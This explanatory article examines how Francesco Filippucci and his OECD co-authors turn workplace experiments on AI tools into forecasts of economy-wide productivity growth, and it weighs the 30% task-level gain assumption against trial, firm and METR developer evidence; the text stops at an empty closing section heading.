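# Francesco Filippucci on whether experimental gains from AI add up to economic growth

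## How the papers turn task-level gains into a growth forecast

Francesco Filippucci is an economist in the Economics Department of the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly high-income countries. He works on productivity and labour markets. Since 2024 he and a few co-authors, most often Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, have published papers that forecast how much artificial intelligence will add to economic growth over a decade. The papers give the authors' own views, not official OECD positions.

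*The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) reports that controlled studies have found AI raises workers' performance by between 14% in customer service and more than 50% in software development. Most of an economy is neither customer service nor software, so forecasting growth requires estimating how much large gains in some tasks would speed up growth in the whole economy.

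Economists measure AI's effect on growth using either labour productivity or total factor productivity (TFP). Labour productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. TFP is output relative to labour and capital combined, so it rises only when the same people, machines and buildings produce more. Forecasters express AI's contribution in percentage points (pp) of annual growth. An increase from 1% to 1.5% a year, for example, is 0.5 pp. That would be a large increase for OECD countries, where labour productivity has grown by only 1–1.5% a year in recent decades.

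Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual labour productivity growth differ widely. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects roughly 0.1 percentage points (pp), because he thinks AI will do little for most economic activities within the decade. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated about 1.5 pp in 2023, starting from studies of whole firms in which AI added some 2.6% a year to the growth of workers' productivity. The consultancy McKinsey gave a range that year that reaches above 3 pp. *Miracle or Myth?*, a November 2024 paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, puts the gain for the United States at 0.4 to 0.9 pp.

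### From tasks to sectors

The starting point comes from Acemoglu. In his own summary of the method, Acemoglu (2024) multiplies the share of tasks that AI automates by the average cost saving, and the product is the gain in TFP. Filippucci and his co-authors do something similar for each sector of the economy separately, with one more factor:

sector gain over ten years = task-level gain × exposure × adoption rate

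The task-level gain is the improvement in speed, output or quality when a worker uses AI for a task. The authors set it at 30% in their main scenarios, close to an average of results from workplace experiments. Exposure is the share of a sector's tasks that AI could help people do significantly faster. The adoption rate is the share of firms that use AI regularly in their core business, so occasionally drafting an email with a chatbot doesn't count.

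Take an imaginary sector in which half of the tasks are open to AI, and suppose that 23% of its firms adopt the technology within ten years. In a firm that adopts, a 30% gain on half the work comes to 15% on all of it. But fewer than one firm in four adopts, so the average for the sector is 30% × 50% × 23%, or about 3.5%. Spread over ten years, that is 0.34 pp of extra growth a year. Now take a sector where AI can help with only 10% of the tasks and leave everything else alone. The gain drops to 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 pp a year. (Both cases illustrate the arithmetic. Neither is a published result.)

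A large experimental gain shrinks quickly in these calculations because each factor reduces it proportionally. A forecaster who halves both the task-level gain and exposure ends up with a quarter of the growth. This explains much of why economists who have read the same experiments reach such different forecasts.

*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), estimates that AI could speed up between 50% and 80% of tasks in finance, information technology and similar services in the G7 countries, depending on its assumed capabilities, but only about 10% to 30% in agriculture, mining and construction. In their 2024 article, Filippucci and colleagues reported ten-year gains of 1–2% in manual work and 15–20% in knowledge-intensive services. The upper figures require above-average adoption. With a 30% task-level gain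 and 80% exposure, a sector gets to 15% only if a little over 60% of its firms adopt AI, and the highest economy-wide rate in that work is 40%. One of their scenarios does assume that knowledge-intensive sectors adopt AI faster than the rest.

Filippucci and his co-authors count the whole task-level gain as total factor productivity (TFP). They reason that a programmer who finishes sooner also frees up the computer and the desk, so the saving applies to capital as well as labour. Acemoglu counts only the labour saving, so he gets a smaller estimate from the same experiment.

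*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) changes one term in the formula. It multiplies by the expected increase in adoption over the next ten years, whereas the earlier papers used the level that adoption would reach. Some firms had already adopted AI by 2026, and any gains they had already made would not count as future growth.

The formula gives a one-time increase in the level of output, which the authors spread over ten years. It does not imply permanently faster growth. In an abstract for the American Economic Association's 2026 conference session *AI and Productivity*, Martin Baily and co-authors compare this kind of gain to the light bulb. Productivity grew faster while the bulb was spreading. Growth then returned to its old pace, with productivity at a higher level. Faster growth would last longer if AI sped up invention, but the three-factor formula has no term for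 that.

### From sectors to the whole economy

The simplest way to get a national figure is to add up the sector gains, each weighted by the sector's share of value added (the value of what it produces minus the cost of the inputs it buys). Economists call this Hulten's theorem, and it is a good approximation when the gains are small. Suppose the two imaginary sectors make up an economy, and the highly exposed one accounts for a quarter of it. If that sector gains 3.5% over ten years and the other gains 0.7%, the economy gains about 1.4%, or 0.14 pp a year.

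That sum holds the economy's structure fixed, so Filippucci and his co-authors feed the sector gains into a multi-sector model based on work by the economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi. Each sector combines labour and capital with inputs from other sectors, in proportions the authors take from national input-output tables. Households divide their spending among the sectors' products. When AI makes one sector more productive, its prices fall, and buyers throughout the economy adjust their purchases.

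Part of the adjustment adds to growth. If accountants and software suppliers become cheaper, a furniture maker's costs fall too, even if it never uses AI itself. But the adjustment also slows growth, because sectors with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy as their products get cheaper, so the slow sectors weigh more in the total. This drag is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

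*Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025), a slide presentation of the 2024 paper, gives an example from the last technology boom. Between 1995 and 2007, TFP in US computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800%. Over the same years, the industry's share of value added, and therefore its weight in the national average, fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

The strength of the drag depends first on demand, specifically on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch towards something when its relative price falls. At an elasticity of one, a sector that gets cheaper sells just enough extra to keep its share of total spending, and there is no Baumol effect. Below one, sales rise too little to keep that share. If the price of tax returns halved, for example, people would not buy twice as many, so they would spend less on tax returns and more on other things.

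The growth forecast also depends on whether labour and capital can move between sectors. In *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief use a simplified version of the model, with labour as the only input, to show that aggregate growth is lower when workers can't leave the sectors where productivity is rising. This is counterintuitive because, in textbook accounts of the Baumol effect, workers pull average growth down by moving from fast-growing sectors to slow ones.

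Their equations are simple enough to try out. Say an economy consists of legal work and care work, equal in size, and AI doubles productivity in legal work while care stays as it was. Set the elasticity at 0.5, so that demand responds weakly. If workers can move, some lawyers become carers, the relative price of legal work halves, and the economy as a whole ends up producing 37% more. If they can't move, every lawyer stays put and turns out twice as much. Clients don't want that much legal work, and they will absorb it only at a quarter of the old relative price. The economy then gains 33%. With an elasticity of one, it would have gained 41% either way. (Again, these numbers are only an illustration.)

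Workers who cannot change sectors produce more legal advice, but people value each additional piece of advice less, and care remains as scarce as before. Letting workers move from law to care turns some of the productivity gain in law into more care.

### Five scenarios

In the 2024 paper, the authors ran the calculation under five sets of assumptions. The adoption rates of 23% and 40% are based on how earlier technologies spread, and the exposure figures start from what language models could do in 2023.

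| Scenario | Task-level gain | Exposure | Adoption after ten years | Demand; movement of labour and capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low adoption | 30% | Language models alone | 23% | Fairly elastic; free |
| High adoption, expanded capabilities | 30% | Language models with added software | 40% | Fairly elastic; free |
| Uneven gains | 30% | Language models with added software | 40% on average, higher in knowledge-intensive sectors | Inelastic; restricted |
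| Very large, concentrated gains | 100% in the three most exposed sectors, 14% elsewhere | Language models alone | 40% | Inelastic; restricted |
| AI with robotics | 30% | As with added software, extended to physical tasks | 40% | Inelastic; restricted |

The headline range for the United States, 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of total factor productivity growth a year, covers the low-adoption, high-adoption and uneven-gains scenarios. The other two scenarios are deliberately more extreme.

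The Baumol effect is largest in the concentrated-gains scenario, where it reduces the aggregate gain by a third. It disappears when robotics is included, because farms and building sites then gain along with banks. The slides and the 2024 article describe the concentrated-gains scenario differently. The slides give the assumptions in the table, while in the article Filippucci and colleagues write of a 100% rise in TFP itself in the *four* most exposed sectors. The article's assumption is far stronger, since a 100% task-level gain would still have to be scaled by exposure and adoption to give a sector's TFP gain.

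In the central cases, the Baumol effect is a modest correction. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) studied 65 US industries in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, the conference version of the paper, and found that the effect becomes large only when demand is relatively inelastic and labour and capital cannot move freely.

A rough check with the three-factor formula supports this. If AI could help with 35% of all tasks in an economy and 23% of firms adopted it, a 30% task-level gain would add about 0.24 pp a year. With half of all tasks and 40% adoption, it would add 0.58 pp. The exposure figures are round numbers chosen for this check, but they lie within the range the authors report for OECD and G20 countries, and the results nearly match the published range of 0.25 to 0.6 pp. The size of the forecast gain therefore comes mostly from the three inputs, though the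 multi-sector model matters for how the gains are distributed and for the extreme cases.

### From TFP to labour productivity

The same forecast is about 50% higher when the authors state it as growth in labour productivity (0.4–0.9 pp) rather than TFP (0.25–0.6 pp). Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, divide growth in labour productivity into three components, which are a better-qualified workforce, more capital per worker, and TFP. A rise in TFP tends to increase capital per worker too, because when the same equipment yields more output, investing in equipment becomes more profitable and firms buy more of it.

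Filippucci and his co-authors allow for this by multiplying the TFP gain by 1.5. That multiplier is consistent with a standard growth model in which capital earns about a third of national income. In such a model, once investment has caught up, labour productivity has risen by the TFP gain divided by labour's two-thirds share. In the imaginary sector with half its tasks open to AI, 0.34 pp of TFP growth would become about 0.5 pp of labour productivity growth.

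The ten-year forecast uses a long-run rule, so it assumes that the investment arrives in time. Filippucci and colleagues themselves call the rule "a simplistic assumption" and apply it outside the model.

### The published estimates

The series began in April 2024 with a review of the evidence, *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth*, by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues. The table gives the main forecasts that followed, all in percentage points of annual growth over about ten years.

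| Paper | Date | Countries | Measure | Range (pp a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Miracle or Myth?* | November 2024 | United States | TFP | 0.25–0.6 |
| | | | Labour productivity | 0.4–0.9 |
| *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* | June 2025 | United States, United Kingdom | Labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 |
| | | Italy, Japan | Labour productivity | 0.2–0.8 |
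| *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* | January 2026 (abstract), May 2026 (published) | United States | TFP | 0.3–0.9 |
| *AI Meets Trade* | March 2026 | OECD countries | Real income per head | 0.1–0.95 (central scenario) |

The last column mixes labour productivity and TFP, so its figures don't track one number over time. The figure 0.9 appears for the United States under both measures, but the TFP figure is the bigger claim because multiplying it by 1.5 gives about 1.35 pp of labour productivity. That is close to the top of the G7 paper's range, which rests on a scenario where AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did. The conference version keeps the 30% task-level gain, so the higher upper estimate must come from another part of the calculation, most likely faster adoption.

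At the 1.3 pp ceiling, AI's contribution would be similar to that of computers and the internet, which added about 1–1.5 pp a year to US labour productivity growth in the decade from 1995. Italy and Japan have lower estimates in the G7 paper because their finance and technology sectors are smaller and their firms are expected to adopt AI more slowly.

*AI Meets Trade* measures real income per head, which is what people can afford to buy and can grow faster or slower than what they produce. A country with little AI of its own still gains when its imports get cheaper, and in some Latin American and central and eastern European members of the OECD, such effects account for up to half of the total benefit. But AI abroad also pushes down the prices of what a country sells. To weigh these two effects, the authors modelled each country in turn as the only one that fails to adopt AI. The country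 still got cheaper imports, but it lost export revenue to competitors who had cut their prices, and its real income did not necessarily rise by much.

Estimates in that paper for OECD countries range from 0.03 to 0.4 percentage points if AI spreads slowly and from 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points if it spreads fast. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom in every scenario, and Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States near the top. Filippucci and colleagues warn against adding any of these numbers to an existing growth forecast, because most forecasts already assume that technology will keep improving.

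## The workplace experiments and the assumed 30% gain

Filippucci and his co-authors took the 30% task-level gain from studies that other economists carried out between 2020 and 2023. Most were randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the AI tool. Every tool in those studies is now several generations old.

### What the researchers measured

The lowest estimate comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed about 5,000 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who worked for a large American software company. In 2020 and 2021 the company introduced an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT language models. The assistant monitored each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore.

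The company introduced the tool in stages, so the economists could compare agents who already had it with agents who were still waiting. That works if the agents who got it early would otherwise have developed much like the rest. (In a 2026 appendix, Filippucci and colleagues list this as a randomised trial. Their April 2024 review has "event study", which fits a staged rollout better.)

Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more cases per hour in the 2023 working paper, and 15% more in the version that Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in 2025. The difference may be mostly a change of units, because the April 2024 review records the effect as a rise of 0.138 in the logarithm of cases per hour, which converts to 14.8%. The published estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 18%, which is the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well.

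Chats got shorter, agents handled more of them at once, and a slightly larger share ended with the problem solved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that when the assistant broke down, agents still did better than they had before they got it, so they had evidently learned something from its suggestions. The gains varied widely between agents, with most going to those who were newer and less skilled.

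The highest estimate comes from a much smaller trial. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 and randomly assigned 45 of them to use GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer works. The other 50 could search the web and use whatever else they normally would. All of them had to write a small web server in JavaScript. They finished when their code passed twelve automatic tests, and those who finished faster earned more.

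Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The estimate is very imprecise because the groups were so small, with a confidence interval of 21% to 89%. The four slowest finishers, who each took more than five hours, were all in the group without Copilot, but Peng and colleagues found that the result held when they left those four out. They did not examine code quality beyond the tests.

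Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), ran an online trial in which some college-educated professionals in the United States had ChatGPT for a set of professional writing tasks. They finished faster and wrote better texts than those without it. In the 2026 appendix, Filippucci and colleagues put the time saved at 40%, with a standard error that implies an interval of roughly 30% to 50%.

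Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 on management consultants in 2023 and graded the quality of their answers. On a task that the model could do well, consultants with the tool scored 39% higher, with an interval of about 35% to 43%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out in their survey of the literature that GPT-4 could make consultants' performance worse on work outside its abilities.

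### Time saved and extra output

These percentages measure different things. The support study measures output in cases per hour, the coding and writing trials measure minutes per task, and the consulting trial uses quality scores.

A programmer who needs 71 minutes instead of 161 to write a server can write 2.26 servers in the time that one used to take, so output per hour rises by 126%. In general, if a tool cuts the time for a task by a share *t*, output per hour rises by 1/(1 − *t*) − 1. For small savings the two percentages are close, with 10% less time giving 11% more output. The gap widens quickly as the savings grow, and 40% less time gives 67% more output.

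When the results are all converted to output, the familiar range of 14% to 56% becomes 15% to 126%. The interval around the coding result also widens, to between 27% and about 800% more output.

In their April 2024 review, Filippucci and colleagues described the coding result as an effect on the number of tasks completed, but the trial had measured time on a single task. Anyone who took that description literally would have thought output rose by 56%, when the data implied 126%. For the professional writing trial, they averaged the time saving with the improvement in quality and got 48%. They correctly labelled the support study's result as cases per hour and the consulting study's as quality.

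Filippucci and colleagues corrected the problem in the 2026 appendix, where they converted every estimate to output and noted that Acemoglu, among others, had treated 40% less time as 40% more productivity. By then their list had grown to seven studies. Matthias Haslberger and colleagues tested ChatGPT on everyday writing and comprehension among working-age people in the United Kingdom. Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues studied programmers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), pooled three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company.

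The table lists the seven from most to least precise. The standard error measures how far off an estimate is likely to be by chance alone.

| Study | Work | Reported effect | Standard error (pp) | As extra output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Customer support | 15% more cases per hour | 1.5 | 15% |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Consulting | 39% higher quality | 1.9 | 39% |
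| Haslberger and colleagues | Everyday writing | 29% less time | 3.2 | 41% |
| Noy and Zhang | Professional writing | 40% less time | 5.1 | 67% |
| Gambacorta and colleagues | Coding | Logarithm of output up 0.53 | 7.8 | 70% |
| Cui and colleagues | Coding | 26% more tasks | 10.3 | 26% |
| Peng and colleagues | Coding | 56% less time | 16.9 | 126% |

The last column repeats the 39% consulting figure unchanged, which stretches the meaning of "output". A report that scores 39% higher is still one report, and the value of the improvement depends on what a client would pay for it.

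The Copilot trial's 126% figure comes from one self-contained exercise, while the field experiments' 26% comes from developers doing their ordinary jobs. Two of the economists behind the trial, Sida Peng and Mert Demirer, also worked on the field experiments, so the gap can't be explained by rival groups of researchers.

### How 14% to 56% became 30%

Filippucci and colleagues have explained the 30% in several ways. In November 2024 they described it as roughly the average for tasks where the estimates are precise. In an October 2025 policy brief they said it came from the three most precisely estimated effects, and they repeated this in *AI Meets Trade*. But in the OECD's slides for a Berlin talk that same month, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the figure was labelled "average of 4 most precise estimates".

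Neither the brief nor *AI Meets Trade* names the three studies, but the standard errors suggest which ones they are. In the table, the studies of customer support, consulting and everyday writing have the smallest standard errors, and their effects average 28%. The April 2024 review points to the same three studies, but there the average is 34%. Almost all of the difference comes from the everyday writing study. The authors first entered its effect as 48%, which combined time and quality over three tasks, and later as 29%, the time saved on an email.

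Adding the professional writing trial as a fourth study brings the average in the table to 31%, the closest match to 30%. These four studies are the only ones that don't involve coding, and in the appendix Filippucci and colleagues justify the 30% partly by its closeness to this non-coding average. So the slides probably describe the calculation better than the papers do, though the authors have not said so.

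The imprecise coding result of 56% marks the top of the range but is left out of the average on any of these counts. It has the largest standard error of the seven, and in *AI Meets Trade* Filippucci and colleagues say they exclude the largest effects, which they found mostly among programmers.

Leaving out a shaky estimate is sensible, but precision is an odd basis for choosing a figure for a whole economy. A study of 5,000 people at one company can measure the gain there very precisely but may still be a poor guide to the gain for accountants or teachers. A plain average also gives customer support a quarter or a third of the weight, regardless of how much of the economy's AI-exposed work resembles it. Weighting each result by how common that kind of work is would make more sense, but seven studies cover too few kinds of work for that.

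The 2024 paper also offers outside support for the 30% figure, but this support is weaker than it looks. Briggs and Kodnani started from a gain of 2.6% a year, which compounds to 29% over a decade. That gain applies to everything a firm's workers do, while the 30% in the OECD forecasts applies only to the tasks that AI can speed up, so the two numbers are close only by coincidence. Acemoglu's task-level gain is also close to 30%, but he drew on some of the same experiments, so his estimate adds little support.

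The authors call 30% conservative because converting time savings to output would raise the figure, several studies found better quality as well as faster work, and models keep improving. *AI Meets Trade* also cites newer research that found gains of 34% to 140% in legal work, which the authors left out of the average.

The 30% gain is a defensible round number, but the experiments don't establish it precisely, and the effect of the conversion depends on which studies are included. With the four non-coding studies, the conversion raises the average from 31% to 41%, which would lift the headline range for US TFP growth from 0.25–0.6 pp a year to about 0.34–0.82 pp. With only the three most precise studies, the average after conversion is 32%, and the forecast barely changes. Using only the customer support study, the one non-coding study in which people were doing their normal jobs, would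 lower the assumed gain to 15% and halve both ends of the published range.

### Whether faster work also saves capital

Economists who accept the 30% figure still disagree about what it applies to. Filippucci and his co-authors treat it as a gain in TFP, while Acemoglu treats it as a saving on labour costs alone and scales it down by labour's share of total costs. Filippucci and his co-authors put that share at around 60%, which would reduce the 30% gain to 18% and the headline range to 0.15–0.36 percentage points a year.

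The experiments favour the TFP reading. A support agent uses one desk and one computer with or without the AI assistant. If she resolves 15% more cases an hour with it, output has risen while labour and equipment have stayed the same, which is what a rise in TFP means. The only new input is the AI, and a full account would subtract the cost of the subscription and computing power. The authors leave this cost out, arguing that competition between AI developers should keep prices low.

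Acemoglu's reading looks better when the gain is used in a forecast for a whole sector. A phone company's support agents can work faster without its masts and cables carrying any more calls. The OECD calculation, however, raises the productivity of all the sector's capital, including the masts.

Suppose a phone company spends €60 of every €100 of costs on wages, €10 on desks and computers, and €30 on its network. AI makes all of its staff 30% more productive, so they can do the same work in 23% fewer hours. If only the wage bill falls by 23%, the company saves €14. If spending on desks and computers falls by the same share, it saves €16. The TFP reading implies a saving of €23, because it assumes that network spending falls too. For this company, Acemoglu's approach is much more accurate. For a freelance programmer whose only equipment is a laptop, the TFP reading would be almost exactly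 right.

The right adjustment therefore lies somewhere between the two and depends on how much of a sector's capital is tied to its workers' time. Filippucci and his co-authors assume that all of it is. That probably overstates the gain in telecoms and other businesses with expensive networks or buildings, and matters less in consulting or software.

A firm saves nothing from an empty desk until it gives up the lease or finds someone else to sit there, and it saves nothing from a salaried worker who finishes early until it gives her more to do. Over ten years it can make both adjustments, so the delay doesn't help to choose between the two readings.

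The choice matters again when the authors multiply TFP by 1.5 to get labour productivity. For a task that AI can speed up in a firm that has adopted it, the authors' reading implies that the 30% gain eventually becomes 45% more output per hour, because workers also end up with more equipment. Acemoglu's reading implies that 18% becomes 27%, which is close to the 30% that the calculation started from. The experiments can't show which reading is right, because they lasted from about an hour to a couple of years and none of them measured whether firms went on to invest more.

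## Whether the gains hold outside the experiments

Filippucci and his co-authors have given several reasons to doubt that the experimental gains will carry over to the wider economy. In their April 2024 review, they warned that the companies in the worker-level studies were early adopters, keener than most to experiment, so a typical firm might gain less. They also thought that the studies probably captured short-term effects, and that a large gain on one task would not translate directly into higher productivity for the firm. In the October 2025 policy brief, Filippucci and colleagues added that controlled experiments may favour cases where AI works especially well.

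To address that last problem, they relied on the most precise estimates. But one of those, the 39% gain in consulting, comes from an exercise within GPT-4's abilities. In the 2026 appendix, Filippucci and colleagues also check external validity (whether a result holds for other people, firms, tasks and times) by leaving out the coding studies, but that average still includes the consulting exercise.

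### From one task to a whole firm

The April 2024 review covers worker-level studies in which people using generative AI did between 10% and 56% better on specific tasks. Older studies in the review, of whole firms using earlier, non-generative AI, put the gain in labour productivity at between 0 and 11%.

The firm-level results are mixed. In surveys from nine OECD countries between 2016 and 2021, firms that used AI were more productive, but in most of the countries the difference became statistically insignificant once economists allowed for the firms' other digital technology. French data showed the same pattern, except among firms that developed AI themselves. Other economists counted AI patents and found a positive effect. Economists studying German firms made a more serious attempt to separate cause from correlation and also found a significant gain.

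Filippucci and colleagues rightly call the two ranges "not directly comparable", because they cover different technologies and measure different things. The gap between them doesn't necessarily mean that most of the gain is lost between the worker and the firm. A firm's productivity averages over all of its work, including work AI doesn't affect. If AI makes a fifth of a firm's work 30% more productive, the firm as a whole gains about 6%, which is in the middle of the older range.

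Newer data on firms point to gains of a similar size. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) found that AI raised output per worker at European firms without replacing labour in the short run. Slashdot's summary of the research, *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, gives the average effect on labour productivity as 4%. Better-run firms are more likely to buy AI, so to isolate its effect, the economists matched each European firm with similar American firms and used the American firms' adoption rates to predict the European firm's rate.

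The OECD formula implies that a firm with half of its tasks open to AI would gain 15% from adopting it, far more than 4%. But the formula assumes that adopters use AI in every task where it helps, and few firms that report using AI in a survey are likely to do that. The formula also assumes that small and large adopters get the same task-level gain, which is harder to reconcile with the European result. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the benefits were concentrated in medium and large firms, and that firms needed to invest in software, data and training to get the full gain.

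Adopting AI can also make a firm less productive at first. In an abstract for the American Economic Association's 2026 session on AI and productivity, Kristina McElheran and co-authors report on US manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. Firms that introduced industrial AI lost productivity and profit in the short run but gained in the longer term, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Older businesses lost most, and about a third of the losses among older plants came from abandoning structured ways of managing production. In *AI and the Global Productivity Divide*, Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the three-factor framework leaves out this dip. A factory installing AI on its production line has more to reorganise than an office buying chatbot subscriptions, so the losses may be smaller in the services that account for most of the gains in the OECD forecasts.

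Software firms show another way a worker's gain can shrink before it reaches the firm. The review article *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, a company that monitors software teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. These figures come from a vendor rather than a trial, but the mechanism is plausible. An experiment that only measures the time until code passes its tests leaves out the time a colleague spends reviewing it.

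### Novices, experts and poorer countries

An average gain of 30% could also mislead if the gain depends on who uses the tool. In the customer support study, agents resolved 14% more cases per hour on average, but the least experienced resolved up to a third more. Studies of taxi drivers and programmers have also found larger gains for less skilled workers. If this were true in general, countries with many low-skilled workers would have the most to gain from AI.

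Chaar and colleagues considered this possibility for low-income and lower-middle-income countries and found little support for it. The evidence that novices gain more comes from comparisons within one occupation. But Matthias Haslberger and his colleagues sampled the whole British workforce for their everyday writing trial and found similar gains across education levels. Some studies suggest that people who know more about a subject get more out of AI.

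The proposed explanation is that highly educated people tend to work in occupations where AI helps more, which offsets novices' larger gains within each occupation. AI may help a new support agent catch up with an experienced one, but it is unlikely to turn a support agent into a lawyer. Chaar and colleagues therefore conclude that, once people adopt AI, the task-level gain is unlikely to differ much between rich and poor countries. They expect poorer countries to benefit less from AI mainly because fewer people there will use it and fewer jobs involve tasks suited to it.

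The occupational explanation fits real jobs better than it fits the British experiment, which gave everyone the same basic tasks. A British sample is also weak evidence about countries where many adults never went to school. In low-income countries, these adults make up 59% of the population.

The customer support study offers more direct evidence, because most of its agents worked in the Philippines, a lower-middle-income country. So at least one of the gains behind the 30% comes from outside the rich world. But those agents worked for an American company, so their results are weak evidence about people who use AI in a less widely spoken language. Chaar and colleagues cite figures from mid-2025 showing that the accuracy of Anthropic's model Claude fell by 21% to 54% when it answered in Yoruba, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria. They treat this as an obstacle to adoption, but it would also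 reduce the gain for people who do adopt AI, because a less accurate assistant saves less time.

Differences in who uses AI can hide novices' larger gains within rich countries too. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas notes that less-skilled workers gain most in small-scale studies, while higher-skilled and better-paid workers appear to benefit more in aggregate data. Experiments can give everyone the tool, but elsewhere people choose whether to use it. Imas thinks the likely explanation for the difference is that those who choose to use AI are not necessarily those who would gain most from it.

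### Newer tests of the 30%

The result hardest to reconcile with the 30% figure comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers to work on large public software projects they knew well. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had contributed to them for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers completed 246 jobs and were paid $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

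Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Becker and colleagues also criticise the earlier coding studies. They point out that the web server in the 2022 Copilot trial was very basic, and that the AI's training data probably included many like it. They distrust studies that count finished pieces of work, since programmers using AI may split the same work into smaller pieces. That objection would apply to the 26% gain in the field experiments at Microsoft and Accenture. In Becker and colleagues' own trial, the programmers defined each job before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a job.

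But 16 experts working on code they know very well are an unusual group, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI is unhelpful in other settings or that later models would be unhelpful in this one.

METR began a second trial in August 2025. By then, many programmers were using AI agents, which can plan and carry out a whole job with little supervision. METR (2026) collected data on 57 programmers and more than 800 jobs. The table shows both trials, with time savings also converted to output per hour.

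| Programmers | Trial | Time per job with AI (confidence interval) | Output per hour (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February–June 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | −16% (−28% to −2%) |
| 10 of the original 16 | From August 2025 | −18% (−38% to +9%) | +22% (−8% to +61%) |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% (−15% to +9%) | +4% (−8% to +18%) |

A 30% gain in output is well within the interval for the returning programmers but above the interval for the new recruits. Taken at face value, the results for the new recruits, the larger group, are evidence against the OECD assumption, even with newer tools.

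METR puts little trust in these estimates, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. People who run several agents at once, or do something else while an agent works, also struggle to say how long each task took. The missing programmers and tasks were probably those with the most to gain from AI, so METR regards the results as a likely lower bound on the gains.

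A later reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates an average speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, with a range of roughly 5% to 25% depending on the context. One of its calculations gives 20%, using values chosen to favour high speed-ups.

People who use the tools report much larger benefits. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

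Company records also point to large gains. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to that figure and estimated with each that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Even if Kwa is right, Anthropic builds AI and is among the earliest to adopt it, so its gains may not be typical of other companies.

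The evidence outside software is more modest. In *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025), Lu Fang and colleagues ran randomised experiments at a large online retailer in 2023 and 2024, adding generative AI to seven parts of the service that customers see. The effects ranged from no detectable change to 16.3% more sales. Higher sales are different from time saved, because a shopper may buy more after getting a better answer without any employee working faster. The economists kept prices and inputs the same, so the extra sales count as higher productivity for the retailer. They add less to the productivity of the whole country, since some of the money would otherwise have gone to another shop.

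Danish data come closest to measuring the effect on ordinary jobs. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, and the records showed no significant effect on earnings or hours.

The 3% covers the whole working week, so it doesn't rule out a 30% saving on some tasks. Someone who saves 30% of the time on a tenth of her work saves 3% overall, but so does someone who saves 10% on three tenths of it, and the survey data don't distinguish between the two. The flat earnings are even weaker evidence against large gains, because employers don't have to pay people more for finishing sooner. The time savings are also the workers' own estimates, and METR's first trial showed how unreliable those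 can be.

### Ten years at 30%

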